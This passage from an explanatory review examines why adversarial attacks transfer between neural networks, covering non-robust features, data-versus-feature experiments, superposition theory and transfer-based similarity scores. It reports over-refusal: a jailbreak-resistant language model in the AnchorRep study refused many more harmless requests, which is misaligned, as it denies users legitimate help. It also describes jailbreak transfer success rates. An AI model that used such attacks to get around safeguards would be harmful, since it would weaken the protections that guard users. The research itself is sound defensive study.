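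To test this, they trained networks on relabelled images, which should teach only non-robust features, and tested them on images made to contain only the features of a robust network. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks trained with random targets should perform at chance, and those trained with fixed targets should do worse than chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, the random-target network scored 24% to 31% and the fixed-target network 22% to 24%. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-target network scored 11% to 14%, just above the 10% expected by chance. The evidence that the two kinds of feature are entangled is therefore fairly good on ImageNet and weak on CIFAR-10.

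All of these networks learned by predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are still useful to networks that learn without labels. They tried three methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. The training images came from the technique that matches hidden-layer responses, with either an ordinary or a robust network supplying the features. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with natural images.

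On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across ordinary training and the three other methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for a particular way of training. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label. A pattern can predict the label and still be of little use to a network that learns to fill in missing patches. But the result narrows the explanation of transfer, because networks trained on the same photographs do not all learn the same non-robust features.

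The attacks transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all learned from labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained on labels and one trained by contrastive learning on the same photographs. Sharing data and architecture was therefore not enough for good transfer, and the training task mattered more. This comes close to the test in the third row of the earlier table, which changes the features while keeping the data and architecture fixed. However, Li and colleagues did not measure how similar the networks' representations were, and a new training method can change both the patterns a network uses and how it represents them.

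### Input patterns and internal features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input. For a deep network, they treat each activation in the last hidden layer as one such function, so it is easy to read their results as a claim about internal features. Springer and colleagues instead use "feature" for a unit in the network and "pattern" for what that unit responds to in the image.

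The relabelling experiment measures only the labels the new network gives to test images. Even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, can learn from relabelled images, as the example with two numbers shows.

The experiment is good evidence that networks trained on labels use some of the same fragile patterns in their data, and that attacks can transfer by changing those patterns. It doesn't support the strong form of the universality hypothesis, because networks whose internal representations have little in common could produce the same results.

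## Changing the data and changing the features separately

In most transfer tests, including those of Ilyas and colleagues, the source and target models had learned from the same images, so the tests could not separate the effect of shared features from that of shared data. Separating them requires changing one while holding the other fixed. One group of researchers has come close to changing only the data, and another to changing only the features.

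### Sources trained on separately collected photographs

*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 published attack methods and found that 16 were tested with overlapping training data for the source and target models. One exception was the original work by Szegedy and colleagues, who trained some networks on disjoint halves of a data set. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* also criticises the usual overlap, arguing that it has probably made transfer look easier than it is.

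To measure the effect, Jalwana and colleagues downloaded about 2 million photographs from services such as Flickr and Google by searching for the ImageNet class names. They picked 25 classes, such as tank, gorilla and koala, and removed mislabeled images by hand. They then trained source networks on about 1,000 images per class. Some source networks only separated one kind of object from everything else, while others had 14 or 25 classes (the paper's tables list 24).

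A generator network turned random noise into perturbations that fooled the source models. It did not take the photograph as input, so the perturbations were universal. The targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2, all trained on ImageNet. The researchers measured how far the targets' accuracy fell on images from six classes.

Perturbations made with a single two-class source lowered the targets' accuracy by 10.7 to 20.5 percentage points, depending on the generator. Generators that always received the same noise as input had the weakest results, perhaps because they fitted the source too closely. Using three two-class sources at once increased the drop to 33.6 points.

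The next table shows the drop in percentage points for each number of classes. The last column shows the usual set-up, in which the sources were trained on ImageNet, like the targets.

| Sources attacked together | 2 classes | 14 classes | 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not tested | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
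| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

The usual set-up produced drops 4 to 14 points larger than the 24-class sources did. More than four fifths of the effect therefore remained when the sources learned from separately collected photographs. The data alone may account for only part of this difference, because the ImageNet sources also had many more classes, and adding classes usually helped the attack.

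Jalwana and colleagues suggest that a network with few classes can rely on crude cues. For example, a network that only has to recognise koalas might use the leaves in the background, and an attack on that cue would do little to a network that has to separate koalas from 999 other classes. But the source networks with more classes were also trained on more images, so the table cannot separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of the number of images.

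The researchers also reversed the roles, using ImageNet networks as sources and their own networks as targets. Accuracy fell by 29 to 34 points for two-class targets and by 27 to 59 points for 24-class targets. They conclude from this that two-class networks are more robust, but the comparison is doubtful. If half the test images belong to each class, a perturbation that makes a two-class network give every image the same label lowers its accuracy by at most 50 points, but a 24-class network that failed the same way would lose nearly all its accuracy.

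Part of the drop in the main experiment may also be unrelated to the sources. Perlin noise and other patterns made without a network also fool ImageNet networks, and Jalwana and colleagues did not compare their perturbations with such patterns. Still, the targets' general fragility cannot explain why the drop grew from 33.6 to 53.9 points when only the sources changed.

The larger problem is that both collections consist of web photographs gathered under the same class names. ImageNet's images also came from Flickr and search engines, so some may appear in both. The new photographs are close to a second sample of the same kind of data, so networks could learn the same non-robust features from them. The experiment largely rules out shared images as an explanation of transfer, but not shared patterns in the images. It is also unclear from the description of the training whether the source models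 started from random weights. If they started from weights trained on ImageNet, they were not independent of the target models' data.

Jalwana and colleagues also trained two-class source models on the target's outputs for images near its decision boundary, but this improved the attack by only about 5%.

### Fake-image detectors with different training data

Mamede and colleagues changed the data more sharply by training detectors on different kinds of fake face. Some were trained only on swapped faces, for example, and others only on edited ones. Overlapping training data did not guarantee good transfer. The detectors trained on all four kinds of fake were trained on every image used for the face-editing detectors. Yet under the attack designed to withstand small rotations and noise, transfer between these two groups was only 13% to 14%, compared with 24% to 34% between the detectors trained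 on all four kinds and those trained on any one of the other three.

Different training data did not protect a detector from an attacker who tried many sources either. For each target, Mamede and colleagues used only sources that had a different backbone and had not been trained on all of the fakes used to train the target. This left 60 to 80 attacks on each image, counting both attack methods. At least one succeeded on 64% of images on average, although a typical attack from a single source succeeded only 7% or 20% of the time, depending on the method. Attacks from different sources evidently succeed on different images. But the detectors' training images all came from one collection of face videos, and many of the sources shared the target's pretraining, so these models still had a good deal in common.

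### Networks trained to have different features

In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) kept the data fixed and changed the features. They trained two small convolutional networks side by side on MNIST and first added a loss term that pushed the networks' weights apart. This had no effect on transfer.

The networks' activations suggested why. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the activations of the two networks at a late hidden layer for the same batch of images. Wiedeman and Wang used linear regression to predict Z₂ from Z₁ and measured the fit by

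R² = 1 − SS_res / SS_total

Here SS_total is the total variation in Z₂ and SS_res is the part the regression cannot predict. In an ordinary pair of networks, R² was 0.991. The two networks had different weights, but one's features were almost exactly a linear transformation of the other's, much as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* argues.

Wiedeman and Wang then penalised this correlation directly. They trained both networks to minimise

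loss₁ + loss₂ + λ · [log(SS_total + c) − log(SS_res + c)]

where loss₁ and loss₂ are the ordinary classification losses, λ is 0.05, and c is a small constant that keeps the logarithms stable. Without c, the term in square brackets equals −log(1 − R²). It is about 4.7 for the ordinary pair and 0.9 for a pair trained with the penalty, whose R² was 0.605. A network cannot lower the penalty by merely rotating or rescaling its activations, because the regression would undo the change. It has to represent different information, or represent the same information in a way that a linear regression cannot recover.

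The penalty had little effect on accuracy, which fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected networks and rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional ones. One-step attacks transferred less often between the penalised networks at all three perturbation limits tested (0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 per pixel), though larger attacks still transferred more than smaller ones. Wiedeman and Wang plot the transfer rates but do not list them. They call the reduction drastic in their preprint, but in the abstract of the 2022 journal version they write only that the penalty "can reduce" transfer.

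The two networks in each pair had the same training images and the same design, so differences in data or design cannot explain the fall in transfer. Pushing the networks' weights apart did not reduce transfer, so the fall does not result from just any pressure to be different. This is the most direct evidence so far that transfer depends on features and not only on data.

Wiedeman and Wang's experiment does not settle which kind of feature matters. If one network learned to read the top half of each digit and the other the bottom half, their activations would be less correlated, but attacks would fail to transfer because the networks used different parts of the input. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown with their marked digits that different input features are enough to stop transfer. Wiedeman and Wang also leave open whether the penalised networks shared less information or encoded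 the same information in ways that were not linearly related. The penalty might also have made the networks less sensitive to attacks in general, which would lower the transfer rate too.

In a second experiment, Wiedeman and Wang compared two paths that had even more in common. They built an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with two separate compression modules between a shared encoder and a shared decoder. A classifier labelled both reconstructions, and the attacker targeted one of the two paths. Without the penalty, nearly every successful attack on one path also worked on the other. With the penalty, the classifier often still labelled one reconstruction correctly. This happened on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the two paths shared their training images and most of their layers. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images somewhat, and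 giving it a weight above 0.1 lowered accuracy greatly. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* later applied the penalty to networks that classify heart signals.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, tried a similar idea on language models. They trained a model so that its activations on harmful requests became less similar to those of a second, fixed model. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), an index that runs from 0 to 1. On Mistral, the success rate of jailbreaks computed on other models fell from 36% to about 1%.

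The training that changed the features also pushed the model towards refusing harmful requests, so the fall in transfer is not good evidence about shared features. A model that refuses more often will resist jailbreaks whatever its features look like. When Wertheizer and colleagues left out the term that pushed the activations apart, the success rate was 0%, even though the two models' activations on harmful requests were about twice as similar (0.58 on the index compared with 0.28). That model also refused many more harmless requests.

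### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, examined how often models agree on the wrong answer. They took images that both networks classified correctly and attacks that fooled the source, and sorted the target's answers into correct answers, the same mistake as the source, and different mistakes. They used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have ten classes each.

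When the target was wrong, it usually made the same mistake as the source. Across targets, the rate of matching mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate, and both rates were higher when the source and target belonged to the same family of architectures. In a test on photographs of 100 types of aircraft, where random wrong answers would match about 1% of the time, untargeted attacks still caused many matching mistakes.

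Different mistakes are harder to explain, because even very similar networks made them. On STL-10, two networks with the same design, training images and initial weights made different mistakes on about 20% of targeted one-step attacks. They differed mainly in the order of their training images. A network and an earlier version of itself also sometimes made different mistakes. With larger perturbations, networks made the same mistake more often, but they did not make different mistakes any less often.

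Waseda and colleagues propose that two networks can disagree in this way even when they use the same non-robust features, because they can weight those features differently. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a cat adds a faint dog pattern with strength 3 and a frog pattern, also faint, with strength 2. One network gives both patterns a weight of 1, so "dog" scores 3 and "frog" scores 2. Another gives the dog pattern a weight of 1 and the frog pattern a weight of 2, so "dog" scores 3 and "frog" scores 4. The first network labels the cat a dog and the second labels it a frog, although both detect both patterns. Doubling the perturbation doubles all four scores and leaves the disagreement in place, which fits the result for larger perturbations.

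To test whether one image can carry patterns for two classes, Waseda and colleagues computed attacks on two networks at once, with a different target class for each. The attack minimises

L(F₁(x′), y₁) + L(F₂(x′), y₂)

where L is the loss, x′ is the altered image, F₁ and F₂ are the networks, and y₁ and y₂ are randomly chosen target classes. It led both networks to their separate targets for 60% of Fashion-MNIST images and more than 90% of images in the other two collections.

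The researchers then repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues twice with the same altered images, once with the first network's target classes as labels and once with the second's. New networks usually learned to classify ordinary images from either set of labels, which suggests that the altered images contained useful patterns for both classes. Of the 20 networks trained this way, 19 scored between 24% and 83% on unaltered test images, where chance is 10%.

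The exception was a ResNet-18 that scored 10.2% on CIFAR-10 after learning from labels aimed at a VGG-16. A VGG-16 trained on the same images and labels scored 71%. The ResNet's training may have failed, or the ResNet may have been unable to use the patterns that worked for the VGG.

These results show that different mistakes can come from shared features, but not that they usually do. Waseda and colleagues built the images to contain patterns for two classes, whereas an ordinary attack might cause different mistakes for other reasons. Because they chose target classes at random, their results could also reflect the leakage of robust features that Goh measured. They offer their explanation as a possible one and do not claim that it covers every mistake. Even so, when two models make different mistakes, that is only weak evidence against shared features.

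They also tested attacks designed to fool more than one source network at once. Targeted attacks computed on a ResNet-18 alone fooled it on 4,586 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. A VGG-16 made the same mistake on 426 of these and a different one on 250. When they added a DenseNet-121 as a second source, the attacks fooled the ResNet on only 3,012 images, but the VGG made the same mistake on 842 of these and a different one on 216. The ResNet and VGG thus gave the same wrong label in 80% of their joint mistakes, up from 63%. Liu and colleagues had found a similar gain on ImageNet.

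### Crossing data with features

The experiments that change the data and those that change the features fit into one design with four combinations.

| | Similar features | Dissimilar features |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | Wiedeman and Wang's ordinary pairs: attacks transfer readily | Their penalised pairs: attacks transfer less |
| Different training data | No clear test among the experiments so far | No clear test among the experiments so far |

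The top row is filled, but only by small networks trained on small images. The networks that Li and colleagues trained on different tasks probably belong in the top-right cell too, but this is uncertain without a measure of how similar their features were.

Several experiments belong in the bottom row, including those with the halves of MNIST, the chest X-ray network and the sources of Jalwana and colleagues. None of them measured how similar the features of the source and target were, so their column is unknown. Other experiments vary the data alongside properties other than features. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) sets out eight cases in which the source and target have the same or different data, architecture and class balance, and *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies four of them to detectors of fake faces. Architecture is a poor stand-in for features, though, because sharing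 an architecture is neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to learn similar features.

The bottom row of the table may not be entirely empty. Wertheizer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Michael Li, Hung Anh Vu and others, *Causes and consequences of representational similarity in machine learning models*, as showing that overlap in training data increases both representational similarity and transfer. However, if data overlap and representational similarity always rise together, such results mainly compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, and cannot show which of them affects transfer.

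The most informative missing case is the bottom left, where networks have similar features but learned from different data. An experimenter could try to create it by reversing Wiedeman and Wang's penalty. They would train two networks on quite different collections of images, adding a term that rewards correlated activations on a third set. If attacks then transferred much better than between networks trained without this term, shared data could not be the reason. Experimenters could also use toy models, where they can set the correlations in the data directly.

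Any such test also needs a definition of "similar", because whether two networks have similar features can depend on the measure. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* gives the example of two networks that compute the same function, although one multiplies its activations by a matrix and then undoes the multiplication in its last layer. Because the function is the same, every attack on the input transfers between them. Their features would be identical by Wiedeman and Wang's R², but a comparison of individual neurons could find hardly any match.

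## How overlapping features could make attacks transfer

Wiedeman and Wang found that attacks transfer less between networks trained to have uncorrelated features, but their experiment does not explain how similar features would make an attack transfer between them. One possible mechanism is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. Networks whose features overlap in the same way would therefore have the same weaknesses.

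### Superposition and interference

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were sparse, meaning most were zero on any given input, the networks stored them in superposition, representing more features than they had dimensions. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart.

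Because these directions are not at right angles, each feature affects the readings of the others, which is called interference. If a network reads a feature by projecting its activations onto that feature's direction, a feature of strength 1 in the pentagon adds cos 72° = 0.309 to the reading of each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.809 to the reading of each of the other two. The network can cancel small false readings by subtracting a little from every output and setting negative results to zero. This works well when few features are active at once.

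An attacker can activate many features at once. Without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small amount of interference. The attacker can change all the other inputs slightly, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the effects add up just as small pixel changes do in a linear classifier.

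Elhage and colleagues limited adversarial perturbations to a tenth of the average input's norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks this explains, since other theories explain it without superposition.

They also tentatively suggested why attacks might transfer. In their networks, features that often occur together tended to be at right angles to each other, or close together if there was not enough room. Features that rarely occur together tended to point in opposing directions. Networks trained on data with the same correlations might therefore arrange their features in the same way.

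### The best attack on a bottleneck network

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, developed this suggestion into a theory and tested it. In their main task, each input consists of several groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Most of the numbers are zero and the rest are random values between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input x into a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then computes a score for each class:

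h = W_e x, z = W_d h

Each column of W_e is a writing direction, the direction in which one input moves the activations h. Each row of W_d is a reading direction, w, which the network uses to compute the score of one class. In the trained networks, the writing and reading directions for each class were nearly the same.

With this task, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after any change by adding up the groups again. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not.

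To make the network choose class b over class a, the attacker needs to raise the margin z_b − z_a. A change δ to the input raises it by (w_b − w_a) · W_e δ. Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, the most effective one satisfies

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

Each input should therefore change in proportion to how much its writing direction overlaps with w_b − w_a, even if the input belongs to neither class.

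### Five classes in a plane

Suppose a network has five classes, one input per class and a two-dimensional bottleneck. Each class uses a single direction of length 1 for both writing to the bottleneck and reading from it, and the five directions are spaced 72° apart around a circle. The best attack from class 0 to class 1 changes each input by its overlap with class 1 minus its overlap with class 0.

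| Input for | Overlap with class 1 | Overlap with class 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0.309 | 1 | −0.691 |
| Class 1 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.691 |
| Class 2 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1.118 |
| Class 3 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0 |
| Class 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −1.118 |

The largest changes fall on the inputs for classes 2 and 4, although the attack is meant to turn class 0 into class 1. Together, the changes raise the margin by the sum of their squares, 3.45.

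A quarter of this attack is enough to fool the network. For an input with a 1 for class 0 and zeros elsewhere, the network gives class 0 a score of 1 and class 1 a score of 0.31. The reduced attack changes the input to (0.83, 0.17, 0.28, 0, −0.28). Class 0 still has the largest value, so it remains the correct answer, but the network now gives class 1 a score of 0.74 and class 0 a score of 0.57. A network with five dimensions could put the classes at right angles, so its scores would equal the inputs and it would still answer correctly.

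Now suppose that a second network, trained from different random weights, has the same pentagon rotated by some angle. The rotation leaves every overlap unchanged, so the same attack again raises the margin by 3.45. Stevinson and colleagues prove this for any rotation or reflection Q of both the writing and reading directions, because Q cancels out:

(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_b − Qw_a) = W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

This is the kind of difference that, according to *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, separates two training runs.

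A third network places the classes at 144° steps. It uses the same five directions, but class 0 is now next to classes 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 4. The five changes contribute 1.25, 1.25, −1.25, 0 and −1.25 to the margin, for a total of 0, and the activations do not change. This network is as accurate as the first on uncorrelated inputs and has the same amount of superposition, but the attack has no effect on it. This attack transfers only if the same classes overlap in both networks.

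### Attacks found by search

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with attacks found by repeatedly following the gradient. They trained five networks of each size and computed 1,000 attacks on each. The average cosine similarity between the attacks and the predictions was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random perturbations, it was about 0.

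This close match is to be expected in the main networks, which are linear from input to scores, so the gradient of the margin is the same for every input and points exactly where the formula does. But the match was equally close, at 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger sizes, when the researchers added a step that set negative scores to zero. Attacks can also succeed without following the formula closely. Among attacks without access to gradients, the cosine with 90 classes was 0.79 for one that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs and 0.55 for one based on random search.

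Removing superposition gives stronger evidence that overlaps cause the vulnerability. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks put the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the others while the rest overlapped, attacks between the overlapping classes did not affect that class's inputs.

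A 2026 version of the paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, varied the crowding more gradually. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. The drop does not seem to be mainly due to extra classes giving the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, because networks with ten classes in five dimensions still scored 87.2%.

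### Correlated inputs and transfer

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks, starting from different random weights, on three kinds of data to test whether the data determine how features are arranged. In the uncorrelated data, each input was active independently of the others. In the paired data, each input in one class was active together with an input in a partner class. In the globally correlated data, the classes formed a ring, and nearby classes tended to be active at the same time.

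The researchers calculated the cosine between every pair of class directions in each network, then measured how well these cosines correlated between two networks. Rotating a network does not change this measure of geometric similarity. The table gives the similarity for two sizes of network, along with the transfer rates from the 2026 version.

| Inputs | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate |
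|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

The 2025 version, which used seven classes in two dimensions, gave transfer rates of 18%, 32% and 94%.

Attacks rarely transferred between networks trained on uncorrelated inputs, even though the networks had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of data. Attacks transferred often only when correlations in the inputs largely determined how the networks arranged the classes.

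However, the three conditions also differ in how hard the inputs are to classify. When neighbouring classes are often active together, their sums may be closer, so a less precise attack may change the answer. This could raise the transfer rate even without more similar geometry. To rule this out, one could compare pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data, some pairs with similar arrangements and some without.

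Correlations in real data also seem to shape how features overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that appear in internet texts. The features formed clusters of related meanings and circular structures, both already seen in language models. These arrangements were more common in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the geometry depends on the training method as well as the data.

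### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

For the 2025 version, Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from five random starts, froze their weights and replaced the final layer with a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, lay close together in the bottleneck, in much the same arrangement for all five transformers. Attacks transferred between the transformers more often as the bottleneck narrowed.

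This fits the theory, because a narrow bottleneck leaves fewer ways to arrange ten classes. But the narrower models were also less robust, which makes attacks transfer to them more easily, as the formula of Demontis and colleagues implies. The narrowest bottleneck also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 81% to 54%. When the researchers gave the adversarial images to the original transformers, the scores shifted similarly but the predicted labels did not change.

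In the 2026 version, they trained the transformers and bottlenecks together and added other data sets and architectures. They reported how attacks related to the geometry but not how often the attacks transferred. For each attack, they compared its profile across the classes in the bottleneck with its profile in the input, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 2/255, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. The geometry of the bottleneck is therefore only weakly related to attacks when each class can have its own dimension, as it usually can in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier.

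Removing the bottleneck did not make the transformers robust either. With the same pixel limit, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that reduced capacity does not explain the vulnerability, since narrowing the bottleneck lowered accuracy on blurred or noisy images much more, from 77.2% to 50.2%. But the figures also suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer is not the main reason these transformers are vulnerable. The cause may be overlap between features in earlier layers, or something else.

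The shared arrangement disappeared when the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs. After further training on CIFAR-10, it classified almost every image correctly. Its classes were about equally spaced in the bottleneck, in an order that varied between random starts. The researchers think the transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 had arranged their classes similarly because they confused the same pairs, such as cats and dogs. A model that rarely confuses any classes has no such pattern to guide the arrangement. If this is right, very accurate classifiers trained on the same data may share less of this geometry than less accurate ones.

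### Robustness and superposition in larger networks

If superposition causes vulnerability, changing one should change the other. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in both directions on toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training networks on adversarial examples made them more robust and reduced superposition.

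These robust networks also withstood attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others. The networks with 72° and 144° steps show that arrangement also affects transfer.

Gorton and Lewis also studied a larger network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in such a network, so they could test only whether training for robustness changes superposition. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features in a large dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust versions' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. This suggests that training for robustness reduces superposition,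 but not that superposition made the ordinary version vulnerable. They did not test whether attacks transferred between networks.

Other results complicate even the direction they tested. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many features a layer effectively represents from how evenly its activity is spread across the dictionary:

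F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Adversarial training raised F by up to 100% in two-class networks and lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

Bereska and colleagues propose that networks with spare capacity gain defensive features, while networks with a hard task and little capacity lose some features. Distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes is much harder than distinguishing CIFAR-10's ten, so the two findings on ResNet18 may be compatible. But networks can evidently become more robust while their superposition increases, so superposition alone cannot determine how vulnerable they are.

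### Attacks on features at right angles

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their 2025 version describes a network that was vulnerable without superposition. The network learned modular addition, representing each number by the heights of several waves at only a few frequencies. It stored these features at right angles, so they did not overlap. It answered every ordinary question correctly, but small changes to its input still fooled it.

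The successful attacks consisted mainly of waves at the frequencies the network had learned. The researchers could also build an attack from these frequencies without gradients. On one example, this attack needed a length of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for an attack found by search. None of the attacks worked on networks that had learned other frequencies, including networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

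A shared task and design were thus not enough for attacks to transfer when the networks computed the answer with different features. A full test of the role of internal features would also measure transfer between networks that learned the same frequencies.

### From data to attack

In the toy networks, correlations in the data influence which features overlap. The overlaps determine the best attack, which also works on other networks with the same overlaps. On this account, shared data helps produce the shared features that let attacks transfer, so the two explanations are compatible. Changing the data may reduce transfer because it changes the features.

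Networks trained on the same kind of data can still arrange their features differently, which removes this reason for attacks to transfer. Wiedeman and Wang caused this with a penalty, and it can also happen when inputs are uncorrelated. This explanation of transfer differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues, in which attacks change patterns that predict the label. In the five-class network, the attack relies most on the inputs for classes 2 and 4, which don't help determine whether class 0 or class 1 is correct.

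Inferring shared geometry from transfer is harder. The example from *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* showed that two networks can compute the same function, and so share every attack, even if the angles between their features differ.

The theory may also apply only to some kinds of attack. Its formula assumes that the attacker can adjust every input freely. Stevinson and colleagues note that universal perturbations, adversarial patches and jailbreaks are more constrained, and may be unable to activate the combination of features needed to exploit interference.

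## Transfer rate as a measure of how alike two networks are

If attacks transfer better between similar networks, the transfer rate could measure how similar two networks are. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) developed such a measure and used it to compare 69 image classifiers. Most other researchers compare the networks' activations, and it is unclear whether the two approaches agree.

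### Similarity by Attack Transferability

The score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), uses images that both networks, F and G, classify correctly. For each image x with label y, the experimenter computes one attack on F, which gives x_F, and one on G, which gives x_G. For N images, the score is

SAT(F, G) = log( 100 · (1/2N) · Σ [ 1(F(x_G) ≠ y) + 1(G(x_F) ≠ y) ] )

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the logarithm is the average of the transfer rates in the two directions, as a percentage. If attacks from F fool G on 30% of images and attacks from G fool F on 10%, the average is 20% and the score is log 20, or 3.0. The highest possible score is log 100, or 4.61. A small constant replaces an average of zero, which has no logarithm.

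All 69 networks were trained only on ImageNet and classified 79% to 83% of its test images correctly. Hwang and colleagues perturbed 5,000 images using projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard form of the repeated gradient steps described earlier, with 50 steps and a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel. They also compared networks that shared an architecture, either ResNet-50 or ViT-S (a small vision transformer). The table converts their average scores back into transfer rates.

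| Networks compared | Average score | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s with different random seeds | 4.23 | 69% |
| ResNet-50s with different learning rates and similar settings | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50s with different training methods | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S networks with different random seeds | 4.21 | 67% |
| ViT-S networks with different learning rates and similar settings | 4.22 | 68% |
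| ViT-S networks with different training methods | 3.44 | 31% |
| The 69 architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

These rates are rough because averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when pairs differ. For example, two pairs with rates of 5% and 45% would appear as 15%, although their ordinary average is 25%.

The 69 networks had learned from the same photographs, but attacks transferred between them only about 15% of the time, so shared training data alone does not produce high transfer. Shared architecture alone does not either, since the rate for ResNet-50s fell from 69% to 26% when their training methods differed. Most of these methods changed how the training images were cropped, blended or otherwise altered, or changed the training schedule. Two of the 22 networks had also learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images, so extra data may explain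 a small part of the fall. The 69 networks also differed somewhat in training method, so architecture is not the only reason for their low average transfer rate.

Resizing may also have lowered that average, because it can blur a finely tuned perturbation. Hwang and colleagues resized each attacked image to fit the target network, since the networks take images of different sizes, from 224 to 299 pixels wide.

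In a regression model trained to predict the score from 13 architectural components, the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as other basic components, such as the activation function. Grouping the networks by score placed ConvNeXt-T, which is convolutional, among transformers that also begin by cutting the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. Every attack has to pass through the input layer, so a measure of sensitivity to pixels should pick up similarities in that layer, but these are weak evidence about features deeper in the network.

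There is no independent measure of similarity to check the score against, so Hwang and colleagues tested whether it predicts how much averaging two networks' outputs improves performance. Averaging can cancel out mistakes that the networks don't share. Across all 2,346 pairs, those with higher similarity scores tended to gain less (correlation −0.32), but the score explained only about a tenth of the variation.

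### Indices that compare activations

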